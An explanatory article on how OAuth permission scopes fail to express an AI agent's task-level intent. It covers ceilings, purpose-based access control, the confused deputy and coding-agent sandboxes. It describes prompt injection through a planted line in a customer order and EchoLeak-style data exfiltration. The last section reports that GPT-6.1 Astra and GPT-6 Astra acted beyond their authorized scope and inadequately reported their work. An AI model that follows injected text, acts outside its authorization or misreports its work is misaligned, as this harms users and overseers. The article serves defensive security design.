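# Expressing an AI agent's intent in its permission scopes

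## What is a permission scope, and what would it mean for it to carry intent?

A permission scope is a named permission, such as "send mail", that travels with the credential a piece of software presents to an online service. When somebody lets a calendar application read their contacts, they approve a scope for contacts, and from then on the contacts service answers the application's requests. The scope names a kind of action and leaves out the reason for it. That was tolerable while each application did one recognisable job, since a calendar application that reads contacts is almost certainly filling in a calendar. (Some researchers did build systems that recorded the reason explicitly, under the name purpose-based access control.)

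AI agents are a harder case. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which receives a request in ordinary language and selects tools to carry it out. The same agent may use one credential to look up an address and later to send invoices, so the service can no longer infer what a call is for from the identity of the software making it. For a permission to carry intent, the limit the service enforces would have to change with the task.

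For example, an office assistant for a customer service employee can draft mail, query customer records and send mail. The employee types "draft a reply to Dana about her late order", where Dana is a customer.

### How the assistant gets its permissions

The assistant most likely gets its permissions through OAuth, a standard for issuing credentials to software that acts on a user's behalf. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, uses OAuth as its primary method for authorizing agents. OAuth has several variants. The one with a consent screen runs like this:

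1. The employee chooses to connect the assistant to the company's mail and customer systems. The assistant's software, which OAuth calls the *client application*, sends her browser to the *authorization server*, the service that obtains approval and issues credentials. Along with the browser go the client's identifier and the scopes it requests, here `mail.draft`, `customers.read` and `mail.send`. (These names belong to the example. Every service defines its own.)
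2. The authorization server has the employee log in and displays a *consent screen*, which lists the client's name and the requested scopes in readable words.
3. The employee approves, and the authorization server returns her browser to the client with a short-lived code, good for one use.
4. The client exchanges the code for an *access token*, a credential that contains the approved scopes or points to a record of them. The exchange runs directly between the two pieces of software, and the employee's password never reaches the client.
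5. Whenever the client needs something done, it sends a request, with the token, to a *resource server*: the service that holds the data or performs the action. In the example the mail system and the customer database are both resource servers.
6. The resource server checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scopes cover this kind of request. Then it acts.

The employee gives her consent in step 3, before any particular task exists. Access tokens often expire quickly, but the client can usually renew them with a second credential without showing the consent screen again, so she might approve the three scopes in March and ask about Dana in June. Nothing in steps 5 and 6 connects the assistant's requests to the sentence she typed.

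When a call arrives, a resource server therefore has only the token and the request to judge it by. The token normally identifies the client, the user, the scopes and the expiry time. The request contains the operation and its details, such as a recipient and the body of a message. The server does not receive the employee's sentence, the documents the model had read before the call, or the calls the model had just made to other services. A request to send a message to Dana looks the same whether the employee wanted the message sent or the model misread "draft".

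Even the caller's identity can be uncertain. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that ordinary bearer tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use one as easily as its owner. Technical measures can confirm who is calling by binding a token to its rightful holder, but they don't show the caller's reason for making the request.

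### What the task needs and what the token allows

| Permission scope | What the Dana task needs | What the token allows |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.draft` | One draft, in reply to Dana's message | Any number of drafts, addressed to anyone |
| `customers.read` | Dana's record and the late order | Every customer record open to the employee |
| `mail.send` | Nothing | Any message, to any address |

The right-hand column shows the assistant's static authority, which is everything its standing credentials allow, whatever the current task. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program should have only the permissions its job requires, but the token grants far more than the Dana task needs.

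Issuing the token was not necessarily a mistake, though. Zhu and Wang (2026) observe in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* that an organisation can have good reason to give an agent a broad credential, because the agent serves several workflows. Tomorrow the employee may ask the assistant to write to every customer whose order slipped this week and send the messages immediately. Removing `mail.send` from the token would suit today's task but prevent tomorrow's. An administrator can set least privilege once for an application, but an agent's privileges have to be limited to what each task needs.

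It is also hard to know in advance what a task requires. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) attribute this to the agent's plan often being incomplete when the user hands over authority. The assistant cannot know which of Dana's orders is late until it queries her record, which may then point to a courier's tracking page that nobody had in mind. Two plans for the same job can also need different permissions. The assistant could write the reply locally or send the order details to an outside writing service, which would disclose Dana's data to another company. Zhou and Zhang argue that an initial grant has to leave room for useful discovery while still limiting what may follow from it.

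Asking the employee to approve each step would avoid the guesswork, but NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex and their approval stops meaning much.

### Tool calls and prompt injection

The language model produces a *tool call*, structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a request to create a draft with Dana as the recipient and a given body. Software around the model, not the model itself, attaches the access token and sends the request to the mail system. A permission scope covers a type of action, such as creating drafts, while a tool call requests one specific action of that type.

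In a conventional application, a developer writes the code that determines when to make a call and with what arguments. Zhu and Wang contrast this with an agent, where the call depends on everything in the model's context at that moment, including the user's request, retrieved documents, results of earlier calls, stored memory and tool descriptions.

This mixture makes *prompt injection* possible, in which an agent treats text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. Somebody could plant a line in the notes field of Dana's order that tells any assistant reading it to mail the customer list to an outside address. The assistant has a legitimate reason to open the order. If the model follows the line, it will query the other records and propose a message with the results, and the token covers both calls. Zhu and Wang give a similar case, in which a user asks for a summary of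 an attachment that contains an order to export all records. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for AI applications, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026).

The same thing can happen without an attack. Zhu and Wang also include model error among the threats they consider: choosing the wrong tool, making a request that covers too much, or drifting from the plan over a long conversation. The assistant might send the reply to Dana because replies are usually sent. The resource server can't distinguish this kind of error from an attack, or from what the employee actually wanted.

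### Expressed, inferred and authorized intent

"Intent" is hard to define in a way that software can enforce, because no authorization server can inspect what the employee privately had in mind. Zhu and Wang avoid this problem by tying the word to the content of the request, and they distinguish three senses of it.

*Expressed intent* is the user's request as stated in trusted conversation input. In the example, it is only the sentence about Dana. The planted line in the notes field is not part of it because it did not come from the user, even though the model reads both as text.

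*Inferred intent* is a system's interpretation of that request. Some component, perhaps a set of rules or another language model, has to turn the sentence into specific actions: read Dana's record, read the late order, and create one draft addressed to her. The employee didn't mention records or databases, so even a faithful interpretation has to add details. It also has to resolve ambiguities, such as which Dana she means if the company has four.

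*Authorized intent* is the part of the inferred request that existing policy and scopes permit. If the inferred request includes payment details but the company bars the assistant from them, the authorized intent excludes them.

This last step can miss errors in the inferred intent, because policy removes only what the organisation forbids. Suppose the system reads "draft a reply" as "answer Dana by mail", so that the inferred intent includes sending. The token contains `mail.send` and company policy allows sending, so the authorized intent includes it too, even though the employee didn't ask for it. Authorized intent can therefore comply with policy and still be wider than the request, which makes the accuracy of the inference very important.

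### A ceiling and an instruction

A *ceiling* here means a limit on what an agent may do for one task, enforced by a component outside the model. A company could instead give the model an instruction, such as writing in the assistant's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) that it must never send mail unless the user says so.

An instruction of this kind may well work most of the time. But it works by influencing the model, as does the planted line in Dana's order, so whether the assistant behaves properly depends on which text the model follows. A ceiling is enforced outside the model. During the Dana task, a gateway between the assistant and the mail system would reject every send request and any draft to another recipient, and the customer database would reject queries about other customers. The model could still propose a forbidden call, but the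 call would fail.

Help Net Security reports similar guidance from Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at Amazon Web Services, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", and they want the check placed in the company's existing access-control system. This is advice from practitioners, one of whom has a commercial interest in security products, and the article offers no experiment to support it. The reasoning is still sound, because an instruction is a poor basis for a security guarantee if untrusted text can compete with it.

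Their proposed remedy is to prevent an agent from fetching any record that its user could not fetch through the normal interface. That rule changes nothing in the Dana task, because the employee is allowed to open every customer's record and write to anyone. The ceiling for a task has to be lower than the user's own permissions, limiting the agent to what the user asked for on this occasion.

Permission scopes meet half the requirements for a ceiling on an agent's actions, because the resource server enforces them whatever the model produces. But they don't depend on the task, and writing a purpose into the token would not be enough to change that. A token with `mail.send` and the label "reply to Dana" permits exactly the same calls as one without the label, unless some component uses the label to refuse particular calls. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this. Structured authorization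 requests replace the bare scope name with a detailed description of the access wanted. Zhu and Wang's design derives a short-lived record, called an intent certificate, from the user's request and checks each proposed call against it. The certificate may narrow the authority that the credentials grant but never expand it.

A ceiling limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't affect how well the agent does its work. Even with a perfect ceiling for the Dana task, the assistant can still write a rude letter or promise the wrong delivery date.

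### The question is officially open

The paper by Booth and colleagues comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds worked examples of security practice with commercially available technology. It appeared as a draft in February 2026, with a comment period from 5 February to 2 April, and consists mostly of questions to industry. One is "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" Others are about how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need; whether authorization policies can change as an agent's context changes; and what can reduce the harm after a prompt injection succeeds. The office assistant would fit the paper's first proposed use case, agents that help staff with everyday work.

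The intent in a permission scope could come from the agent or from the user's request. An agent could attach a statement of purpose to each call, which would help anyone who later reads the logs. But an agent influenced by the planted line might attach "replying to Dana" to a message that contains the customer list, and the resource server would have no way to tell that the statement was false. Zhu and Wang instead start from the user's request and never rely on the agent's account of itself. They treat the model's output as advice that the server must check.

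The centre has published more since, but no finished answer. The concept paper drew over 600 responses, and on 27 August 2026 Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST published *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on them. It treats existing identity standards as the foundation but says they will need to evolve for agents. On 27 October, Harold Booth and three co-authors set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try. That separation is close to the distinction between a ceiling and an instruction. The article mentions no format for expressing what a task is for, and it reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology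 do not yet fully meet every tenet.

In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave the status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The page announces a summary of the comments received and an online resource hub, and it invites further comments on a rolling basis. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference talk on what NIST has learned from the responses, refers to a planned demonstration project. The project's practice guide, which is to include example implementations and build details, does not yet exist.

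## How did earlier systems let the running application stand for purpose?

No computer can observe what an access is for. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, points out that the kernel, the core of an operating system, can detect only stand-ins for purpose: which process opened a file, what started that process, and where the output goes. Many systems have used the running program's identity as the stand-in and granted permissions to the whole program.

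This made sense when developers finished an application's code before anyone ran it, because the application then handled data the same way from one day to the next. It also did a narrow job, so it had few possible reasons to need any particular piece of data. Its developer was known, and the system could check its name or identifier. Zhu and Wang similarly describe the usual caller of an online service as deterministic software (the same input produces the same behaviour) from the application's own developer or a partner company.

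Together, these facts let the person who grants a permission predict what the program will use it for, although none of them is itself a purpose. The accuracy of the prediction is limited by how well that person knows the program.

### Programs that somebody had checked

In *type enforcement*, access depends on which program is running, and the people who write the rules know that program well. W. E. Boebert and R. Y. Kain described the idea in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies*, a 1985 conference paper that Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprint in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. In one of their examples, a secure computer prints classified documents. A labeller program puts the classification at the top and bottom of each page, and an output driver sends the pages to the printer. The printout is safe only if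 the labeller alone can produce labelled pages, nothing can alter them afterwards, and the driver accepts no others.

Earlier designs ranked data by integrity, roughly how confident one could be that nobody had corrupted it, and stopped information from flowing from lower ranks to higher ones. Boebert and Kain showed that no ranking suits the labeller. If labelled pages rank no higher than unlabelled ones, a hostile program can remove a label without breaking any rule. If labelled pages rank higher, the labeller breaks the rule every time it labels a page, so it needs an exemption.

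Type enforcement replaces the ranks with a table that lists what each *domain* may do to each *type*. Every running program belongs to a domain, which identifies the subsystem it is part of, and every object has a type, which identifies the format of its contents. For the printing job, user programs can write unlabelled pages, only the labeller's domain can write labelled ones, and the driver's domain can read labelled pages but not unlabelled ones.

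When a program asks for access to data, the machine starts with the rights that their security levels permit. It then removes any rights that the data's list of authorized users doesn't allow, and any that the table doesn't allow. Except in a few privileged domains, each step can only remove rights. Zhu and Wang's intent certificate follows the same rule four decades later.

Although the table doesn't mention purposes, giving the labeller's domain write access to labelled pages amounts to giving access for labelling, because the labeller does nothing else. Boebert and Kain's security argument also requires a proof that the labeller inserts the correct label. Access is refused if the table has no entry for it, so, as Roy observes, an auditor can check the whole policy by reading the table. (Linux has type enforcement today in a component called SELinux.) In the 1985 prototype, the table changed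 only when somebody installed a new version of the security core, so the designers had to know both the programs and their jobs in advance.

### Programs that the user had to judge

Phones brought per-application permissions to people who had never checked any code. Traditional desktop systems let an installed program use anything its user could use. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) describes how iOS and Android instead ran each application as a separate process with its own user ID and few privileges. An application needed the owner's agreement to use something sensitive, such as the camera or the contact list. Android then listed an application's requests at installation, and agreeing to them gave it permanent access. iOS asked the first time an application wanted a resource. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda) also describes mobile systems in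 which users manage access at installation or at run time.

Either way, the owner had to guess the purpose from what the application appeared to be, which is easy when a map asks for the phone's location. Roesner and colleagues objected that an installed Android application could use its permissions at any moment, not only when a function its owner wanted required them. They cited studies in which many applications requested more permissions than they needed, while users paid little attention to the permission lists and showed little understanding of them. On iOS, the prompts seemed pointless to anyone who already meant to grant access, so people learned to ignore them.

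OAuth extends the arrangement to services at different companies. A developer normally registers a client application with the authorization server and receives an identifier for it. Registration establishes which software is requesting access, but the basic protocol does not tie that software to one use of the data. The user infers the reason for the request from a name such as "calendar" on the consent screen.

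Boebert and Kain wanted proof of what the labeller did before relying on its identity. Phone owners and OAuth users usually have only the application's name and a short description to go on.

### Writing the purpose down

An alternative is to record purposes explicitly and compare them. Byun and Li set out a full model for doing so in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (2008). They started from a mismatch between access control and privacy policies. Traditional access control rules specify which users can perform which actions on which objects. In a privacy policy, a company promises to use customer details for particular purposes, such as billing and resolving problems with the service, and may not say who can see them.

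Byun and Li define a purpose as a reason for collecting or accessing data, and they arrange an organisation's purposes in a tree, with general purposes above the specific ones they include. Their example tree contains:

- General-Purpose
  - Admin
    - Profiling
    - Analysis
  - Purchase
  - Shipping
  - Marketing
    - Direct
      - D-Email (which includes Special-Offers and Service-Updates)
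      - D-Phone
    - Third-Party
      - T-Email
      - T-Postal

Each piece of data has an *intended purpose*, which is a pair of sets taken from the tree: the *allowed* intended purposes (AIP) and the *prohibited* intended purposes (PIP). Each attempt to use the data has an *access purpose* (AP). The system works out the purposes that the label really permits, written IP\*, and then looks for the access purpose among them:

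IP\* = AIP↓ − PIP↕

An access complies if and only if AP is in IP\*.

AIP↓ means the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. PIP↕ means the prohibited purposes and everything both above and below them. The prohibition extends upwards because a general purpose includes its specific ones. If a customer has ruled out third-party marketing, the system must also refuse a query whose stated purpose is just "Marketing", which could include it.

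Suppose a company may use a customer's contact details for administration and direct marketing, but the customer has refused marketing email. The allowed set is {Admin, Direct} and the prohibited set is {D-Email}.

1. The system expands the allowed set downwards. Admin brings in Profiling and Analysis. Direct brings in D-Email, D-Phone, Special-Offers and Service-Updates.
2. It expands the prohibited set in both directions. Below D-Email are Special-Offers and Service-Updates, and above it are Direct, Marketing and General-Purpose.
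3. It subtracts one from the other, which leaves Admin, Profiling, Analysis and D-Phone.

A query for Analysis succeeds, and so does one for a telephone campaign. A query for Direct fails even though Direct is in the allowed set, because direct marketing in general includes email. (The two sets are an example of Byun and Li's own. Their manuscript prints the answer without D-Phone, but their definition leaves it in, since D-Phone is neither above nor below D-Email.)

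A prohibition always overrides a permission. Byun and Li acknowledge that the prohibited set is not strictly necessary, because an organisation could leave those purposes out of the allowed set. They keep the prohibited set partly because some policies are prohibitions by nature. For example, to comply with the US law on children's online privacy, a company might decide never to use data about children under 13 for marketing. An explicit prohibition ensures this however broad the allowed set is.

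These labels can apply to a whole database table, a column, a row or a single entry. In one sample table, John's income is available only for administration, Jack's for anything except third-party marketing, and Paul's for any purpose. The system modifies each query to return only the data whose labels permit the query's purpose.

### Three ways to learn a purpose

The comparison is exact, but someone or something has to supply the access purpose it relies on. Byun and Li consider three ways to obtain it.

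The simplest way to learn a request's purpose is to ask the requester. This "requires complete trust on the users", because an employee who wants addresses for a mailing can give the purpose as "shipping". EPAL, an IBM language for writing company privacy policies, had a similar gap. According to *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025), it relied on the application to validate purposes.

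An organisation can instead register a fixed purpose for each application or stored procedure (a small program kept inside the database). If a procedure can only print shipping labels, whoever runs it is reading addresses for shipping. This is per-application access with the purpose stated explicitly. Byun and Li found that this method can't handle complex applications, which "may access various data for multiple purposes". A single registered purpose would be wrong for part of what such an application does, and a list of several wouldn't show which one applied to the current query. Roy, who wanted to let a compiler, but not a coding agent, read certain files, counts an ordinary software build among these applications.

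The system can also infer the purpose from context, using the application's identity along with the employee's role, the kind of data and the time. For example, if an employee in the shipping department looks up a customer's address through a particular application during business hours, shipping is a reasonable conclusion. Byun and Li caution that inference may be difficult to do both accurately and efficiently.

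They chose to have the requester state a purpose and then check it. A database query in their system ends with its purpose, as in `SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`, and the system checks that the user's role permits that purpose. An administrator can attach conditions to the role. In their example, members of the e-marketing team can claim the service-updates purpose only if their record shows that they handle update information, and only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.

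The check prevents a shipping clerk from claiming to do marketing, but it can't verify that a permitted claim is true. An employee authorized for both analysis and service updates can claim either purpose. More recent designs still involve human judgement. In van Binsbergen and colleagues' system, privacy experts supply the facts and legal judgements about each case, and the software uses them to decide whether a use of personal data is lawful.

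### A compiler that served two masters

Even a program with an ordinary, well-understood job can use a permission for the wrong purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what its author, Hardy, called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and gave that name to the compiler. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

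An identity check would have passed. The right compiler was running, nobody had tampered with its code, and it had permission to write in SYSX. But Tymshare had granted that permission for statistics, and the compiler used it to write a user's debugging output. Hardy explains that the compiler's authority came from both its own licence and the user who ran it, and that it "had no way of expressing these intents" when it opened a file.

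Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse every file in SYSX either, because some users may legitimately have access to that directory. Checking for the billing file by name would protect only that file, and SYSX contained other sensitive ones. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and state whose authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two hats.

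A stricter table of programs and files would have solved only part of the problem. It could have kept the compiler away from the billing file, but the compiler needed to write to the statistics file, so a user could have destroyed that file instead by naming it as the place for debugging output. Hardy notes that any solution has to protect the statistics file as well.

His own solution was *capabilities*, references that each identify an object and authorize the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no such capability to give. The compiler would use each file under the authority of its capability, instead of looking up file names under whatever authority it happened to have.

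Hardy's single anecdote shows that such failures can happen without any fault in the program's code or identity, but it can't show how often they happened. Hardy also worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on capabilities. A capability doesn't record a purpose either, but it avoids the problem by keeping the user's authority separate from the compiler's.

### A user's gesture as the grant

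Roesner and colleagues inferred intent from the user's actions. Under *user-driven access control*, a person grants access by doing the thing that requires it. An application that needs a photograph leaves room on its screen for a camera button. The button, which they call an *access control gadget*, belongs to a separate, privileged program that manages the camera, and the application can't redraw or press it. When the user clicks, the privileged program takes one picture and immediately passes it to the application. The application never gains access to the camera, so it can't save the permission for later, when the camera may be pointing at something else.

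A click is evidence of intent only if the user saw the real button and pressed it themselves. The kernel therefore activates a gadget only when nothing covers it and it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. This defeats an application that makes the button appear just as the user is about to click there. The kernel also ensures that the click comes from a physical device, since another program could otherwise generate one.

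When the user clicks the camera button, the application can take a single picture, while a record button gives it access to the video stream until the user presses it again. Access is harder to limit when it continues without the user. For predictable cases, such as a monthly text message about the rent, the user sets a schedule on a gadget. Less predictable events require permanent access, which 5 per cent of the popular Android applications in the researchers' study needed. The researchers also ran two user studies, with 139 and 186 participants, and report that their approach matched people's expectations better than existing systems did.

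Per-application access would give the same photo application the camera whenever it requested access. The gadget gives it one photograph, when the user wants one taken, so the system doesn't have to guess a reason from the application's name. The application's identity still matters, because the user has to recognise which application will receive the photograph, and Roesner and colleagues leave fake applications out of scope. Their design also doesn't control what an application does with the photograph afterwards.

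It also needs a suitable control for each kind of access. An application can combine permissions, such as a photograph with a location, but only in ways the system already offers. Otherwise a malicious application could put every permission behind one button. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a forerunner of its own proposal, in which a written task replaces the gesture.

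### When an application's identity is enough

An application's identity reveals the purpose of an access when the application has only one reason for that kind of access. This test applies to each permission separately, so an application that does many things can still pass. A messaging application, for example, might use the camera only to attach photographs and the contact list only to fill in recipients. Tymshare's compiler did far less, but it failed the test because it had two reasons to write in SYSX.

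The prediction also has to stay true after the grant. If an update gives a calendar application a new feature that mails everybody in the contact list, the original consent no longer reflects what the application does. The system also has to verify which program is calling, which a bearer token alone can't guarantee.

Who chooses the target also matters. The labeller adds labels according to rules that its designers verified, but the compiler wrote wherever its user told it to, with authority that the user didn't have. When an outsider can direct a program's permissions in this way, the program's job is not enough to establish the purpose, since the outsider's may be different.

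Even when all of this holds, the application's identity shows what an access is for but not how much access the job needs. A calendar app filling in one invitation may still be able to read every contact.

If a program needs the same kind of access for several reasons, its developers can sometimes restore the link between program and purpose by splitting the program up. Boebert and Kain put the labeller and the output driver in separate domains, and their machine switched domains when a program called a procedure that its own domain could not run. In Byun and Li's setting, a company could replace one large application with several stored procedures and register a purpose for each. Both approaches require someone to know, before the program runs, which part of the code serves which purpose.

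## What breaks when one agent drafts, queries and sends?

The office assistant presents the same client identifier whether it drafts a reply to Dana, mails every customer whose order was delayed this week, or looks up a phone number. A resource server can't distinguish these jobs by checking that identifier.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to systems that judge all of a caller's later actions by one fixed set of permissions. These systems also have little information about how sensitive the data is, what the caller did earlier or who will eventually receive the result.

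### How an agent fails the conditions

The identity of a piece of software reveals its purpose only if the software has a single reason for each kind of access, keeps behaving as the person who approved it expected, and is not directed by outsiders. An agent can pass an identity check as well as any other software, but it fails these three conditions.

The assistant's reason for reading customer records depends on what the employee last asked it to do. If the company registered a fixed purpose for the assistant, as Byun and Li considered doing for database applications, that purpose would be wrong as soon as she asked for something else.

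No one can predict the assistant's steps by reading its code, either. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) points out that two runs of the same prompt on the same data can produce different sequences of tool calls. Boebert and Kain could ask for a proof that their labeller inserted the correct label, but nobody can prove in the same way what the assistant will do with `mail.send`. An agent's behaviour can change from one day to the next without an update, whereas a calendar application would need one before it started mailing people.

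Outsiders also have more influence over an agent than they had over older programs. The Tymshare user who destroyed the billing file could choose where the compiler wrote its output but couldn't change its task. A line planted in Dana's order can give the assistant a different goal, and the person who planted it doesn't need an account at the company.

An agent's token can also outlast the task that required it. Auth0 describes a common shortcut in which a user gives an agent all of her own permissions in a customer system, and the agent keeps them for every later action, whatever the task. Applications have long kept permissions between uses too, but a calendar application did so because its job was ongoing. The assistant, by contrast, can still read customer records after it finishes Dana's draft, when it has no current need to.

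### Seven combinations instead of three

The assistant holds permissions to draft, query customer records and send mail, so it can use them in any combination. If the company had bought a separate application for each task, each would hold only one of these permissions.

| Permissions used together | What a single program can do with them | Available to one of the three applications? |
|---|---|---|
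| Draft | Save text for the employee to check | Yes |
| Query | Look up customer records | Yes |
| Send | Send a message | Yes |
| Draft, query | Put customer details in a draft for her to check | No |
| Draft, send | Save a draft and send it before she has checked it | No |
| Query, send | Send customer details to any address | No |
| Draft, query, send | All of the above | No |

Three permissions have 2³ − 1 = 7 non-empty combinations. Three single-purpose applications with one permission each can use 3 of them, while an agent with all three permissions can use all 7. If a company connects more tools and the number of permissions grows to ten, ten separate applications can use 10 combinations and one agent can use 1,023.

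Most of these combinations are harmless, and some are the reason for having an agent. The Dana task, for example, needs both drafting and querying. The count also leaves out the order of the calls and their arguments, both of which affect the outcome. A message sent before a query, for instance, can't contain that query's result.

With three separate applications, an employee who wanted to email someone a customer's record had to copy it from one program and paste it into another herself, and she knew why she was doing it. With the assistant, the record passes from one tool to the next through the model's context, and no person has to handle it.

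### Why query plus send matters most

Consider what happens if the assistant follows the planted line and mails a customer's record to a stranger:

1. The assistant requests the record. The customer database finds `customers.read` in the token and returns it.
2. The record enters the model's context, along with everything else the model has read.
3. The assistant requests a message to an outside address, with the record in the body. The mail system finds `mail.send` in the token and sends it.

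Both servers applied their rules correctly. The company would have wanted a rule about data moving from the database to the mail system, such as "customer records may not go to outside addresses", but the database had no information about the later message, and the mail system had none about where the text came from. The assistant could mail the record only because it had both `customers.read` and `mail.send`.

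Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, names three things that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to get data out. In the office assistant, `customers.read` provides the first two, because the same order contains Dana's details and the planted line. Either mail or an outside writing service could be the way out, so removing `mail.send` helps only if the assistant has no other tool that passes text to an outsider. Microsoft acknowledged a real case in June 2025, the EchoLeak flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant. It said the flaw let an unauthorized attacker "disclose information over a network", according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), which reports no evidence of malicious use.

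Data can also reach the wrong people without an attacker. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) repeats a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer connects an agent to a Slack channel with her own credentials. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, the agent opens files that the officer may read, and its answer shows everyone in the channel what the chief executive earns. Kolhe argues that OAuth suited applications that returned data to the user who authorized the access. The agent's answer goes to other people, and nobody checks what they may see.

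Kolhe's remedy is to work out who will see the answer before the agent retrieves anything, then fetch only what all of them may read. This would have protected the salary. It is harder to apply to Dana's reply, because the assistant might need an internal warehouse note to explain the delay correctly, even though Dana shouldn't see the note. Kolhe, who leads the agent security business at Okta, an identity company, presents the remedy as an architecture and doesn't report a test of it.

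### A compiler and an agent with the same identity

In the office example, identity fails to separate one purpose from another. Roy's study of a coding agent found that identity may not even separate the agent from the programs it runs. Roy uses the agent on a flow solver, a program that simulates fluid motion. The agent edits the solver, builds it with a compiler, and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Some of the source files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The solver can't be built without these files, but anything the agent reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. Roy therefore wanted a simple rule that would let the compiler read the files and stop the agent from reading them.

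Four mechanisms limited the agent's access to the files. A container limited the agent to a particular user account and set of directories. Permission rules in the harness, the software that runs the model and executes its tool calls, blocked certain commands and file paths. A sandbox restricted which paths the agent's shell commands could reach. An instruction file stated the rule for the model in plain language.

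Only the instruction file could express the purpose, but it didn't enforce it. The other three mechanisms enforced their limits but couldn't specify which program was reading. The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, under the same user account and in the same container, so these mechanisms can't distinguish a read by the compiler from a read by the agent, even though the two differ in why the file is opened and where its contents go.

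Roy's permission rules were an attempt to make up for this by listing forbidden commands, and four revisions over five weeks took the list from 14 rules to 586. The last revision added no new commands, but it had to extend the rules for fifteen existing ones to a protected file they should already have covered. The rules also blocked a good deal of unrelated work, because the harness refused a whole chain of commands even when only one of them broke a rule. This happened in 54 of 64 refusals over seven weeks.

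A more capable mechanism would not fully solve the problem. Roy discusses a research system that records which process started which. The compiler inherits the agent's restrictions in this system, so the build fails. Exempting the compiler fixes the build, but the agent can then use the exemption because it starts the compiler and reads its output. This is Hardy's confused deputy, with an agent in place of the user. Roy concludes that any complete solution must also limit what the compiler returns, and he doesn't claim to have one.

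The study covers a single deployment, and Roy classified the mechanisms himself, mostly from documentation and known software behaviour. He ran only two of his fifteen test cases. He also takes the position of an ordinary user, and an administrator with full control of the machine could install stronger enforcement. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed. These limits would weaken any estimate of how often such protections fail, but Roy doesn't attempt one. They matter less for his general conclusion, because in any deployment, a rule that names only a file path can't distinguish between the programs reading the file.

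### Telling the model to stay within its task

OpenAI's experience in the autumn of 2026 is evidence against relying only on an instruction and a model that follows it well. A company might decide to do that if an instruction can express a purpose and the enforcing mechanisms can't.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reported that the model stayed within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. "Scope" here means what the user has authorized for the task, not an OAuth permission. Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ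 reports* adds that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

The same model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The same difficulty applies to the office assistant. If the mail system rejects a draft, the employee would want the assistant to try again, but not to find another way of reaching Dana.

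The press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra show that a model can get worse at obeying limits from one version to the next, even when its developer controls the training and tests for the problem. A customer who depends on an instruction therefore can't be sure it will work as well after each update. The reports give no failure rates, so they can't show how often an instruction would fail in an office.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and in some of them the model kept acting against targets after being told they were out of scope, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have affected its behaviour.

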